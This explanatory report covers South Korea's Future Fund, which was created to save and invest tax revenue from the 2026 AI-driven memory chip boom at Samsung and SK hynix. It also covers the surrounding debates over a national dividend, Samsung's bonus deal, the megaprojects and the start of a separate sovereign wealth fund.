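# South Korea's Future Fund for tax revenue from the AI chip boom

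## How South Korea taxes and spends, and how AI demand raised its revenue

The Future Fund (미래대응기금) is a South Korean government fund that will save and invest part of the tax revenue from a boom in memory chips. Demand from data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) set off the boom, and two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, have earned most of the country's profit from it. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed the fund's law on 2 December 2026 along with the 2027 budget, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The first English reports called it the "future response fund", which is what the Korean name means.

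The fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, a budget ministry official said after the vote, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). A trillion won was then worth about $750 million, which makes the fund roughly $152 billion. That is almost a quarter of the 825 trillion won that the government plans to spend in 2027.

### The budget and the taxes behind it

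South Korea's central government divides its money among a general account, a set of special accounts and several dozen funds. The general account is the main budget, which gets most of its income from taxes and pays for most ordinary government work, from defense to welfare. A special account holds money for one purpose, often from its own tax. For instance, the special tax for rural development pays for programs in farming and fishing areas. A fund has its own law and income, and usually its own investments. The largest is the National Pension Fund.

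The difference matters for the Future Fund because permission to spend from the general account normally lapses at the end of the year, while money left in a fund stays there. A government that wants to keep one year's taxes for later years therefore has good reason to put them in a fund. It can also shift a fund's money between spending items, within a limit, without going back to the National Assembly, so an opposition party has good reason to watch how the money is used.

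Taxes made up 385.0 trillion won of the government's 605.4 trillion won in total revenue from January to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026). Most of the rest came from social security contributions and the income of funds. On this broad measure, the government ran a surplus of 20.4 trillion won. Without the social security funds, whose money it owes to future pensioners and other claimants, it ran a deficit of 32.0 trillion won, even during the boom. Central government debt stood at 1,369.4 trillion won.

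Korean budget law classes certain national taxes, including income tax, corporate tax and value-added tax, as domestic taxes (내국세). Customs duties and taxes earmarked for a specific purpose, such as the rural tax, are excluded. Two large grants depend on domestic tax revenue. The education grant, which goes to the local offices that run public schools, was 20.79 percent of domestic taxes until a reform in 2026. The local government grant, for provinces, cities and counties, is 19.24 percent. Together the two formulas sent about 40 percent of domestic tax revenue to local education offices and governments regardless of their needs that year, so the grants grew whenever revenue did. In August 2026 the government proposed the first overhaul of the education grant in 55 years (이, 2026, *‘150조원+α’ 미래대응기금 신설된다…추가·초과세수 적립하고 교부금도 55년만에 개편*).

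During the year, the government can ask the National Assembly for a supplementary budget, which revises the revenue forecast, the spending or both. It did so in spring 2026 to protect the economy from the effects of a crisis in the Middle East. The government planned to pay for the extra spending from excess revenue alone, according to asiae.co.kr's *National Tax Revenue Up 3.8 Trillion Won Year-on-Year* (2026). The first additional revenue from the chip boom thus went into that year's budget through a supplementary budget, the usual method in Korea.

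Two ministries, which were one until the start of 2026, manage South Korea's taxes and spending. The Ministry of Planning and Budget (the budget ministry) drafts the budget and designed the Future Fund. The Ministry of Finance and Economy (the finance ministry) sets tax policy, forecasts revenue and publishes the monthly receipts. It also designed a separate sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

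### Memory chips and the profits of 2026

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers. A processor has to read a large part of those numbers from memory to produce each piece of an answer, and it sits idle whenever the memory cannot deliver them fast enough. Makers of AI processors therefore place high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. This is a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections that carry data in parallel. Data center servers also need large amounts of ordinary working memory and storage.

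Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They cannot expand quickly, since a new factory takes years to build. The production lines they switch to AI memory also stop making ordinary memory for computers and phones, so a jump in demand raises prices across the whole market. The cost of running a factory changes little when prices rise, so most of the increase becomes profit, and profit shrinks just as fast when prices fall.

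Samsung and SK hynix's profits in 2026 are far larger than in any earlier year. In the first half, Samsung reported an operating profit of 146.7 trillion won and SK hynix about 98 trillion. *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) compares the total, 245 trillion won, to a third of the government's annual budget. *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that on 30 September the finance ministry projected the two companies' combined operating profit for all of 2026 at 638 trillion won, up from 91 trillion in 2025. That projection, made with three months of the year left, implies about 393 trillion won for the second half.

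### From profit to tax

The share of announced profits that companies pay in corporate tax varies. Samsung's and SK hynix's published profits include their subsidiaries' earnings, which do not count toward the parent company's taxable income. Tax credits for research and for investment in factories in South Korea then reduce the tax owed, as 권 (2026) pointed out in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*.

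The tax also comes late. A company whose financial year ends in December files its final return for the year in the following March. Before that, in August, it makes an interim payment toward the current year's tax. Companies in the large business groups draw up provisional accounts for January to June, file by the end of August and, if they owe more than 10 million won, pay in two instalments running into September. 이 (2026), in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*, set out these steps. For the chipmakers the calendar looks like this:

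| Profits from | Type of payment | Month of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, less the tax paid in the interim round | Final | March 2026 |
| January to June 2026 | Interim | August and September 2026 |
| July to December 2026 | Final | March 2027 |
| January to June 2027 | Interim | August and September 2027 |

A year's corporate tax receipts from such a company therefore depend on its profits from roughly July of the previous year to June of the current one. For 2026, that period included the first half's profits of 245 trillion won. The larger profits that the finance ministry projected for the second half, about 60 percent of the year's total, count toward 2027 receipts.

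In the first half of 2026, Samsung and SK hynix earned 245 trillion won but paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax, mostly on their 2025 profits. Samsung paid about 4.0 trillion won and SK hynix about 7.2 trillion. Their combined payment was 167 percent more than in the first half of 2025 but, as 권 noted, still less than in the first half of 2019, after an earlier chip boom.

The government's total corporate tax receipts followed the same pattern. From January to July, corporate tax from all companies rose by only 4.4 trillion won from a year earlier, to 51.8 trillion, according to *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026). By the end of September, the year-on-year increase had reached 51.9 trillion won. About 47 trillion of that increase therefore came in August and September, the months of the interim payment. Analysts at KB Securities, a Seoul brokerage,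 had predicted that the two chipmakers would make interim payments of around 50 trillion won or more. The official total covers every company, so it cannot confirm that forecast exactly, but the size and timing of the increase are consistent with it.

The government expected Samsung and SK hynix alone to pay around 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, according to a June article, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026). The most the two companies had ever paid in one year was 15.6 trillion won, in 2019. Much of the 125 trillion depends on profits they had not yet earned at the time of the forecast, including those of early 2027.

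Other taxes brought in money sooner. Employers withhold income tax from wages and bonuses and pass it to the government within weeks. Facing a strike threat, Samsung reached a deal with its unions under which workers in its memory division could each receive bonuses of up to 600 million won (about $450,000) in 2026. In September, the finance ministry forecast that income tax revenue would grow by 16.9 percent over the year, to 152.4 trillion won. It attributed the growth to bonuses in the chip and financial industries and to a large special dividend from Samsung, on which shareholders pay income tax.

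The AI boom also raised tax revenue through the stock market. Samsung's share price rose by more than 170 percent in the first half of 2026 and SK hynix's by more than 300 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*, and trading surged. The government charges a securities transaction tax on the value of shares sold, whether the seller makes a gain or a loss, so its revenue follows trading volume. The tax raised 6.8 trillion won in the first half, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's tax revenue grows 17.4 pct in H1* (2026). Trades on the KOSPI, the main share market, also carry the special tax for rural development. Through September, the two taxes together brought in 17.8 trillion won more than in the same months of 2025, while revenue from income tax, a far bigger tax, grew by 15.7 trillion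 won.

Chips account for only part of this increase. Total tax revenue through September was 95.4 trillion won higher than a year before, and corporate tax supplied a little over half of the increase. Part of the gain in income tax came from sales of real estate. In October, with the interim payment over, revenue still rose by 6.0 trillion won. Income tax contributed most, helped by capital gains on shares, followed by value-added tax, which rose because of higher imports, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026). Some of these gains are indirect effects of the chip boom and some have other causes, but the published receipts do not separate them.

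### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Excess revenue is the amount by which a year's receipts exceed the official forecast for that year. Above-trend revenue is tax revenue projected to exceed its long-term growth trend. The government calls it "windfall revenue" in English, and it is the Future Fund's main source. If the finance ministry forecast a boom perfectly, the boom would produce plenty of above-trend revenue but no excess revenue. In 2026, the ministry's forecast was far off.

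In August 2025 the government forecast national tax revenue of 390.2 trillion won for 2026, according to asiae.co.kr's *Next Year's Tax Revenue to Reach 390 Trillion Won*. The supplementary budget of April 2026 raised the forecast by 25.2 trillion won to 415.4 trillion, which became the baseline for measuring excess revenue.

By June a further excess of about 15 trillion won looked likely. *반도체·증시 훈풍에 올해 초과세수 15조 전망…‘기금·펀드’ 등 미래투자 새판 짠다* (송, 2026) described two ways to estimate it. The first assumed that receipts would keep growing at the January to April rate, 15.4 percent over the year before. Revenue for the year would then reach 431.5 trillion won, 16.1 trillion above the baseline. The second used the share of annual revenue collected by the end of April, which had averaged 38.6 percent over five years, and gave an excess of only 9.7 trillion. Both methods projected the rest of the year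 from months in which the chipmakers had paid almost nothing on their 2026 profits, so neither could capture the jump in August.

The finance ministry published its own new estimate on 30 September:

| Date | Tax revenue for 2026 (trillion won) | Above the April baseline (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, original forecast | 390.2 | |
| April 2026, supplementary budget | 415.4 | |
| 14 June, projection from receipts | 431.5 | 16.1 |
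| 27 September, early reports of the new estimate | over 465.4 | over 50 |
| 30 September, finance ministry estimate | 478.6 | 63.2 |

Corporate tax made up 35 trillion of the 63.2 trillion won, according to *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'* (임, 2026), a report for the news agency Newsis. Company accounts appear with a delay, so the ministry uses an AI model to estimate operating profits before they are published. The finance minister told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the ministry had also used the model for the spring supplementary budget, and that the model had not predicted the boom. Chip earnings had grown much faster than expected. The minister did not say how large the model's errors had been.

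In December the figure in public discussion was 56.2 trillion won. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026), a News1 article, gave this as the year's excess revenue from domestic taxes, of which 10.8 trillion, or 19.24 percent, goes to the local government grant. The figure is lower than September's 63.2 trillion because it covers fewer taxes. It excludes the special tax for rural development, which grew fast with share trading but is not classed as a domestic tax. June's estimate of 15 trillion covered all national taxes, as September's did, so the expected excess roughly quadrupled between the two, in less than four months.

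The forecast for 2027 rose even more. On 13 July the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said that national tax revenue in 2027 would pass 500 trillion won, compared with an earlier forecast of 412 trillion, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026). By September the government's forecast was 584.4 trillion, about 106 trillion more than its new estimate for 2026. Corporate tax accounts for about 80 trillion of that increase.

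At 216.7 trillion won, corporate tax would exceed income tax, which the finance ministry forecast at 180 trillion won (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Corporate tax would supply 37.1 percent of national tax revenue, double its 18.6 percent share in 2024. If Samsung and SK hynix pay the 125 trillion won forecast in June, they would account for more than half of corporate tax and about a fifth of all national taxes.

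### The shortfalls of 2023 and 2024

The government had recently overestimated revenue by large amounts. Memory prices collapsed in late 2022, and the chip businesses of both companies lost money in 2023. National tax revenue that year was 56.4 trillion won below the original budget. Chip profits were already recovering in 2024, but revenue still fell short by another 30.8 trillion won, partly because final returns filed that March covered the bad results of 2023.

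Corporate tax accounted for 24.6 trillion won (44 percent) of the shortfall in 2023 and 15.2 trillion won (49 percent) in 2024, 임 reported. Those amounts cover companies in every industry, so lower corporate tax from chipmakers can explain less than half of either shortfall. The rest came from other taxes, and a chip recovery alone would not have eliminated the shortfall.

In 2025, revenue fell short of the original budget for the third straight year, by 8.5 trillion won. But a supplementary budget had lowered the forecast by 10.3 trillion won during the year, so the finance ministry closed the year's accounts with revenue 1.8 trillion won above the revised forecast. On that basis, Financial News' *National Tax Revenue Rose by 1.8 Trillion Won Last Year* (2026) reported that the country had avoided a third straight shortfall.

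Over the three years, the government collected 95.7 trillion won less than its original budgets projected. For 2027, it was counting on 125 trillion won from two companies.

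## May and June 2026: proposals for sharing the chip gains

On the night of 11 May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, President Lee Jae Myung's chief of staff for policy, posted an essay of more than 7,000 characters on Facebook. He wrote that if the AI boom produced record excess revenue, the government should return part of it to all citizens, a principle he called a "national dividend" (국민배당). Others had already asked for a share of the chip gains. In late April, a lawmaker who chairs the ruling Democratic Party's farmers' committee had argued that the country owed rural areas part of the benefit because free trade agreements helped chip exports at those areas' expense. Samsung's workers were threatening to strike over bonuses. But Kim's posts often gave early signs of the president's economic policy, and investors and politicians read this one as a plan.

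### The national dividend

Kim gave two reasons for the dividend, which Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) quoted at length. First, the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base that produced the gains, so no single company could take the credit. Second, profits in the AI era concentrate by nature. He said people who already own productive assets gain a lot through the market, while many middle-income households get only indirect benefits, such as the extra purchasing power of a stronger won. Kim pointed to Norway, which put its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund in the 1990s and shares the returns with society under fiscal rules.

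Kim wrote that without excess revenue from the boom, the dividend was "a pipe dream." In earlier posts he had predicted historic tax revenue in 2026 and 2027 if the boom lasted, and had called the official forecasting system outdated. The finance ministry's September estimates later supported both points.

Kim suggested using the money for startup assets for young people, a basic income for rural communities, support for artists, stronger pensions for the elderly and accounts for AI training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* He also mentioned paying down national debt or saving the money in a sovereign wealth fund. Despite the proposal's name, he was not mainly proposing a cash payment. The Future Fund later included separate accounts for youth, regions and education, which all appear on his list in some form.

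Kim proposed no new tax, but many readers thought he wanted to take more money from the chipmakers. Excess tax revenue comes from taxes the government already collects, so sharing it costs Samsung and SK hynix nothing more. Sharing "excess profits" would mean taking some of what the companies keep after tax, through a new levy or political pressure. Kim used the two terms interchangeably, as Herald Business' *Excess profit → excess tax revenue → excess profit* pointed out. At one point he asked how to institutionalize "structural excess profit" and gave the national dividend as the answer, so the misreading had some basis in his text.

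The People Power Party, the main opposition party, attacked the post as a plan to take company profits. Its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, compared it to communism. Park Su-young, a senior member of the parliamentary finance committee, argued that the chip industry is cyclical and that nobody knew when the boom would end. He asked where companies would find the money to invest if operating profits went to unions and the public.

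Kim then explained that he meant tax revenue, and the president's office called the post a personal opinion. On 13 May President Lee wrote on X that reports of a plan to distribute company profits were "malicious fake news," as Sung (2026) reported in *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom's Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits*. The next day his office sent a letter of complaint to Bloomberg, which had described the idea as a way of sharing profits. Bloomberg issued a correction, and Lee praised it on 21 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*

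Lee Byung-tae, an honorary professor at the science and technology university KAIST and vice chair of the president's committee on regulation, objected on behalf of shareholders. He called the dividend the product of a "feudal" view of companies and a violation of market principles and shareholders' rights, as 박 (2026) reported in *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"*. In shareholder capitalism, whatever remains after a company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes belongs to its owners. This is a strong argument against a special levy on chip profits, but a much weaker one against the proposal as Kim clarified it, because shareholders have no claim to corporate tax that the company owes anyway. The argument would become stronger again if citizens came to rely on the dividend and a later government raised corporate tax to keep paying it.

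### The share-price fall of 12 May

On the day after Kim's post, the KOSPI share index came within a point of 8,000 for the first time and then fell sharply. The Asia Business Daily's figures give the following course:

| Point in the day | KOSPI | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | 7,822.24 | |
| Opening | 7,953.41 | +1.7% |
| High, in early trading | 7,999.67 | +2.3% |
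| Low | 7,421.71 | −5.1% |
| Close | 7,643.15 | −2.3% |

Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) linked the swings to investors' uncertainty about the proposal and reported that the index recovered some of its losses after Kim clarified it. According to razomua.media's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%*, a strategist at the bank Lombard Odier also blamed the post, citing the speed of the fall.

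Brokers in Seoul also blamed the fall on overheated chip shares, tension in the Middle East, worries about US inflation and uncertainty over policy, according to 김 (2026) in *김용범 정책실장 'AI 세수 환원' 언급에, '팔천피' 눈앞서 급락*. Foreign investors were also taking profits after the KOSPI had risen 86 percent since the start of the year.

The timing casts doubt on the view that Kim caused the fall. His post had been public overnight, but the market opened higher, and Samsung and SK hynix reached record prices that morning. The index began to fall only around 10 a.m., and it fell again in the afternoon, after the clarification. Still, foreign investors may have learned of the Korean-language post only through later news reports, so the calm opening does not rule it out as a cause. The post probably added to the fall in an already vulnerable market, but nobody has shown by how much. Any damage was brief, since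 the KOSPI was above 9,100 by 23 June. When Kim repeated his call for a debate on sharing AI gains the next day, some analysts again blamed him for a drop in share prices, according to 金融界's *重申利益共享！韩国总统政策首席称AI时代需研究如何分配增长红利* (2026).

### The Samsung bonus settlement

Samsung's workers, meanwhile, were bargaining for a fixed share of the company's profits. They compared themselves mainly with workers at SK hynix, which had agreed to give employees 10 percent of its annual operating profit, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Samsung's union demanded 15 percent for chip workers. Nearly 48,000 of its members planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May, as RTÉ reported in *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal*. The labor minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former union activist, mediated at the request of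 both sides, which is rare for a minister in South Korea. The union suspended the strike the day before it was due to start.

Under the deal, Samsung's chip workers get 10.5 percent of their division's operating profit in shares and another 1.5 percent in cash, according to eNCA's *Samsung workers approve bonus deal after big AI profits*. The share bonus has no upper limit. It runs for ten years, provided the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035, according to The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026).

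Union members approved the deal on 27 May with 73.7 percent of the vote. It covers about 78,000 chip workers, who could each receive roughly $370,000 for 2026, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). If all of them did, Samsung would pay out about $29 billion, or 44 trillion won at the exchange rate at the time. That is almost three times the 15 trillion won in excess tax revenue that looked likely in mid-June to be available for the whole country.

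The settlement created new grievances. In a second Samsung union, only 21.1 percent of members approved it, because workers outside the chip division get much less. A union of consumer electronics workers went to court to block the deal. A group of shareholders also threatened to sue, according to Digital Today, objecting that Samsung would take the bonuses out of operating profit, before taxes and dividends. South Korea's central bank was concerned that bonuses on this scale could raise household spending and increase inflation, Fortune (2026) reported.

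### Solidarity wages and wider bargaining

On the day of the Samsung vote, Kim Young-hoon called for a public debate on sharing large companies' excess profits and announced a forum on a "social solidarity wage." The term comes from the Nordic countries, where national wage bargaining aimed at similar pay for similar work, however profitable the employer. The minister wanted some of the chipmakers' profits to go to workers at their suppliers and subcontractors. He defined excess profit as what a company has left after taxes, financing costs and overheads. Unlike the national dividend, his proposal concerned company profits, and this made it harder for the government to insist that it was only talking about taxes.

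Kim Young-hoon explained the idea in a Reuters interview, which Hong Kong's The Standard published as *South Korea labour minister calls on tech firms*. Companies that beat their profit targets would share part of the gain with suppliers, for example by paying higher contract prices, and suppliers could then spend more on their own staff. He said that Samsung had 1,700 suppliers and that local communities provided its water and electricity. He worried that large bonuses would draw even more young people away from small firms, which already struggle to recruit. Official data showed that the income gap between the top and bottom fifths of households widened in the first quarter by the most in six years.

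The People Power Party called this a dangerous form of state intervention. The minister answered that paying suppliers more was "reinvestment", since better suppliers would make the chipmakers more competitive.

Yang Kyung-soo, who leads the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, said workers and management should negotiate over excess profits and that the talks should also cover subcontracted workers, Jung reported. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told its members that profit distribution should not be a subject of collective bargaining. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said that under current law no third party could decide how much a particular company's workers should receive.

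Critics also asked what makes a profit excessive. Excess tax revenue can be measured against the official forecast, but there is no agreed level of normal profit for a chipmaker. The Korea Economic Research Institute argued that excess profit is extremely difficult to measure in practice. Others asked why companies should share their profits when nobody shares their losses, or why chips should be treated differently from oil refining, which has also had windfalls. Samsung and its union avoided the problem by agreeing on profit thresholds for Samsung alone. A national rule would need a threshold that made sense for every company it covered, and the minister did not offer one.

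Ahn Jong-ki, a labor researcher at Korea University, suggested that the government could encourage companies to raise subcontractors' pay, rather than force them to, by favoring those that do in public contracts, taxes and regulations. Each company would decide how much to raise pay, but the government would give up money or leverage it could use elsewhere.

### Saving and investing the revenue

The economic ministers wanted to invest the chip gains. On 29 May the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, wrote that the country had to channel chip profits into "productive reinvestment for the future." The next day the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, called for bold investment in "the next memory chip." The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, wanted to invest in advanced industries and the social safety net. Officials widely understood these statements as a rebuttal of the labor minister, according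 to *'Share semiconductor profits vs. reinvest them'* (Kim, 2026). The labor ministry postponed its forum indefinitely.

The government needed a way to save the tax revenue before it could invest it. As late as 14 May, the president's office denied ordering a review of how to use the chip revenue. By mid-June, the finance ministry wanted the money for its sovereign wealth fund, while the budget ministry wanted it for its future fund. Both ministries wanted to save it for future projects rather than use it for short-term spending.

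Under a proposal made on 25 June, the government would put excess revenue into a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens, according to Edaily's *반도체 초과세수, 펀드 만들어 '국민 배당' 지급해야* (2026). Such a fund could keep paying after the boom, but the payments would start small. Dividing 15 trillion won among about 52 million people would give each person a single payment of roughly 290,000 won. If a fund invested the same sum and paid out an annual return of 4 percent, each person would get less than 12,000 won a year, or about $8. The fund would have to be far larger to make a noticeable difference to household incomes.

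### President Lee's position

At a press conference on 8 June, Lee was cautious about sharing company profits. He said that workers, shareholders, the government that had funded research and the taxpayers who had paid for subsidies could all claim to have contributed to them, and that he had not reached a conclusion. He doubted that profits were a proper subject for labor disputes. Herald Business quoted him as saying that pressing companies to give up part of their profits was "in some ways similar to raising the corporate tax." He wanted an international discussion because he thought that if South Korea did this alone, its companies might leave and foreign ones might stay away.

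The president was more definite about excess revenue. He said the government should use it to raise the economy's growth potential and invest for coming generations, and should not make repaying national debt the priority, as Yi (2026) reported in *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*. This position was close to the economic ministers' and became the basis of the Future Fund.

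Two days later, The Economist published an interview in which Lee sounded more willing to redistribute profits. He said a basic income grant could pass part of companies' excess profits on to ordinary people, as The Korea Times reported in *Lee says Iran war makes N. Korea less likely to give up* (2026), and that very profitable new industries might require a rethink of the tax system. His office quickly explained that he meant a challenge the country might face one day, not any specific company. Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* took this to mean that his policy on excess revenue had not changed. On that reading, basic income was a long-term possibility, and investment was still the plan for the current revenue. But Lee had again spoken of profits when his office wanted to talk about taxes, and he had accused the press of confusing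 the two a month earlier.

On 24 June, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said he was considering how to link the wealth created by AI to a basic income, according to Edaily's *김민석 총리 "AI로 창출된 막대한 부, 기본소득과 연계 고민"* (2026). He returned to the idea in November as leader of the Democratic Party, proposing a "K-Bonus" from excess revenue.

By then Lee had begun to focus on young people. At a Cabinet meeting on 23 June, he said the chip boom had widened the gap between people who owned shares and people who did not, and that the young were the largest group left behind. Many had no stable job or income to save from. He said the government had to acknowledge that record bonuses and share prices felt to them "like stories from another world," as The Korea Times reported in *Lee calls for policies supporting young people* (2026). At the same meeting, he suggested using excess revenue to lower fuel taxes,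 which would help households immediately but leave nothing to invest.

Young people disagreed about sharing the profits of AI companies. Some feared that it would discourage investment and leave them with fewer jobs, while others hoped it would reduce inequality, according to 나 (2026), in *"일자리 위축" vs "양극화 해소"…'AI 이익 공유' 청년도 분분*. On 23 June, Lee told his ministers to expand opportunities for the young "across all areas of life," but he left open how to pay for it.

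## July 2026: the government announces the fund

On 5 July 2026, President Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced that the government would create the Future Fund. He was speaking to senior officials and Democratic Party leaders at the prime minister's residence in Seoul, eight weeks after Kim Yong-beom's post about a national dividend. Kang said the country must not spend the extra tax revenue "carelessly at this critical moment," as Yi reported in *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (2026). He wanted to invest it for future generations.

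Kang named three uses for the money. The fund would support three industrial megaprojects that the government had presented six days earlier. It would pay for measures against "K-shaped polarization," in which one part of the economy rises while another declines. It would also help people in their 20s and 30s with housing, startups and jobs. The list, which did not include a cash dividend, combined the economic ministers' wish to invest with Lee's concern for the young.

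Kang did not say how large the fund would be, what legal form it would take or how much it would save. He gave no rule for deciding which revenue would go into it. He called the money "additional revenue" (추가세수), although in June he had used the legal term, "excess revenue". On 6 July the People Power Party dismissed the new term as wordplay that undermined fiscal principles, according to the news agency Newspim.

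The government had a practical reason for the change. On 13 July the government and the Democratic Party said they expected additional revenue until 2030 (박 and 조, 2026, *당정, '미래대응기금 신설' 정부안 발의키로…"2030년까지 추가세수 가시화"*). Once the official forecasts included that revenue, a fund limited to excess revenue would receive none of it. But the opposition's suspicion was also reasonable, because the government could decide for itself how much tax revenue to call additional until it published a definition. In August it defined additional revenue as revenue above trend.

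The two sides also agreed on 13 July that the government itself would submit the fund's bill. At a fiscal strategy meeting that day, Lee said the fund would concentrate on four areas: the future, young people, the regions and education. He said the country needed a "strategic investment platform" for bold and sustained investment (문, 2026, *李 "반도체 추가세수로 '미래대응기금' 신설…4대 분야 집중 투자"*). The four areas became the fund's program accounts, some under different names.

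An official description in August also settled the Future Fund's legal form as a fiscal fund of the state. The description appeared in *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an issue of a magazine that the state research institute KDI publishes with the economic ministries. It used "excess revenue" for the money the fund would store, so the government's publications did not use the new term consistently.

### The three megaprojects

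Lee had presented the megaprojects on 29 June with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, the parent group of SK hynix. The projects cover semiconductors, "physical AI" (AI that controls machines such as robots) and data centers. The president's office put the cost at 1,558 trillion won, according to Theresia (2026) in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*. That is more than twice the government's annual budget, but companies would provide most of the money.

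| Part of the plan | Location | Planned investment (trillion won) | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory chip factories | Southwest, with Gwangju as Samsung's leading candidate | 800 | Samsung and SK hynix, 400 each |
| Factories for high-bandwidth memory | Chungcheong, in the center | 81 | Chipmakers, including 56 from Samsung |
| Data centers, first phase to 2029 | Regions outside the capital area | 550 | SK Group, GS Group and Naver |

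These three items total 1,431 trillion won, which leaves 127 trillion for everything else, including robots. The southeast would specialize in chipmaking materials, parts and equipment. The government also promised to speed up construction at Yongin, a chip complex south of Seoul, and to double the country's memory production capacity within five years, as Yi (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*. SK hynix now plans to finish its fourth Yongin factory by 2033 instead of 2045.

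The government wants South Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030 and to rank among the top three countries in AI robots. It plans to introduce more than 1,000 robots for specific industries each year and to develop a general AI model for controlling machines within three years. *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) describes a planned cluster for robots and their parts at Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the southwestern coast. Hyundai Motor Group is among the investors there. Samsung plans to build humanoid robots in Gumi, in the southeast.

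The first data centers would have a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The companies and the government want to reach 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, at a total cost of more than 1,000 trillion won. The government plans to encourage the use of Korean AI chips, power equipment and cooling systems in the centers.

Companies would pay for the factories and data centers, and the government would help them get electricity, water and land, according to 안 (2026) in *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약 [메가프로젝트]*. The government also promised to cut the time needed to develop an industrial complex, previously more than ten years, by more than half. Its own stated investment in next-generation chips is just over 30 trillion won over 15 years, or about 2 trillion a year. On 13 July Lee said the government would also provide transport, housing, schools and medical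 care near the new sites. Kang's statement that the Future Fund would support the megaprojects therefore did not mean that the fund would buy the factories.

The companies' figures are plans and can change. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors, covers 2026 to 2040 and lists no board decision. It describes the sums as a guideline that depends on market conditions. BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (2026) noted that SK hynix will invest in the southwest in stages, according to demand and with its board's approval. If memory prices fall, the companies may delay their factories in the same years that the Future Fund receives less revenue. The government could then have paid for power lines and roads well before any factory needs them.

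The megaprojects are also regional policy. About half of South Koreans live in and around Seoul, and most of the country's chip factories are there too. The South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026) called the plan Lee's boldest step yet to connect the country's technology ambitions with his promise to narrow regional gaps. Kang said on 5 July that each region would build a cluster around its own strengths, and that the government did not want to spread the same industries evenly across the country. He cited Silicon Valley and Texas's chip industry as examples of such clusters.

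This policy has limits. The government is not asking the chipmakers to move what they already have, and Samsung plans, according to its notice, to spend 1,650 trillion won on Yongin and its existing chip complexes, about four times what it plans to spend in Gwangju. The southwest would gain a large new industry, but the capital region would keep growing and might even keep its lead.

송 (2026), in *[영상] 3대 메가 프로젝트는 '호남 밀어주기?'…동남권은 '빈껍데기'*, reported complaints from the Busan area that the plan favored Honam, in the southwest, and left the southeast with an "empty shell." Honam is the Democratic Party's traditional stronghold, so the choice of site was bound to look political. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, gave business reasons for preferring Gwangju, including its electricity, water, workforce and incentives.

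Finding workers may be harder than finding money. *'Race against time'* (Park, 2026) reports that many workers do not want to leave the Seoul area and that the industry's suppliers are dispersed. *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects* (Lee, 2026) cites experts who warned that shortages of skilled workers and gaps in infrastructure could slow the expansion. The Future Fund could pay for training and housing, but either would take years to give Gwangju a workforce like the one around Yongin.

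### The sovereign wealth fund

On 31 July the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, announced a different fund, a sovereign wealth fund that would start in 2027 with 20 trillion won ($13.9 billion) and invest in South Korean companies in strategic industries, such as AI, chips, robotics, defense and biotechnology. About 16 trillion won would be the government's shares in state-run financial institutions, including the Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea. The other 4 trillion would be shares it had accepted as payment of inheritance and gift taxes, as Lee (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*.

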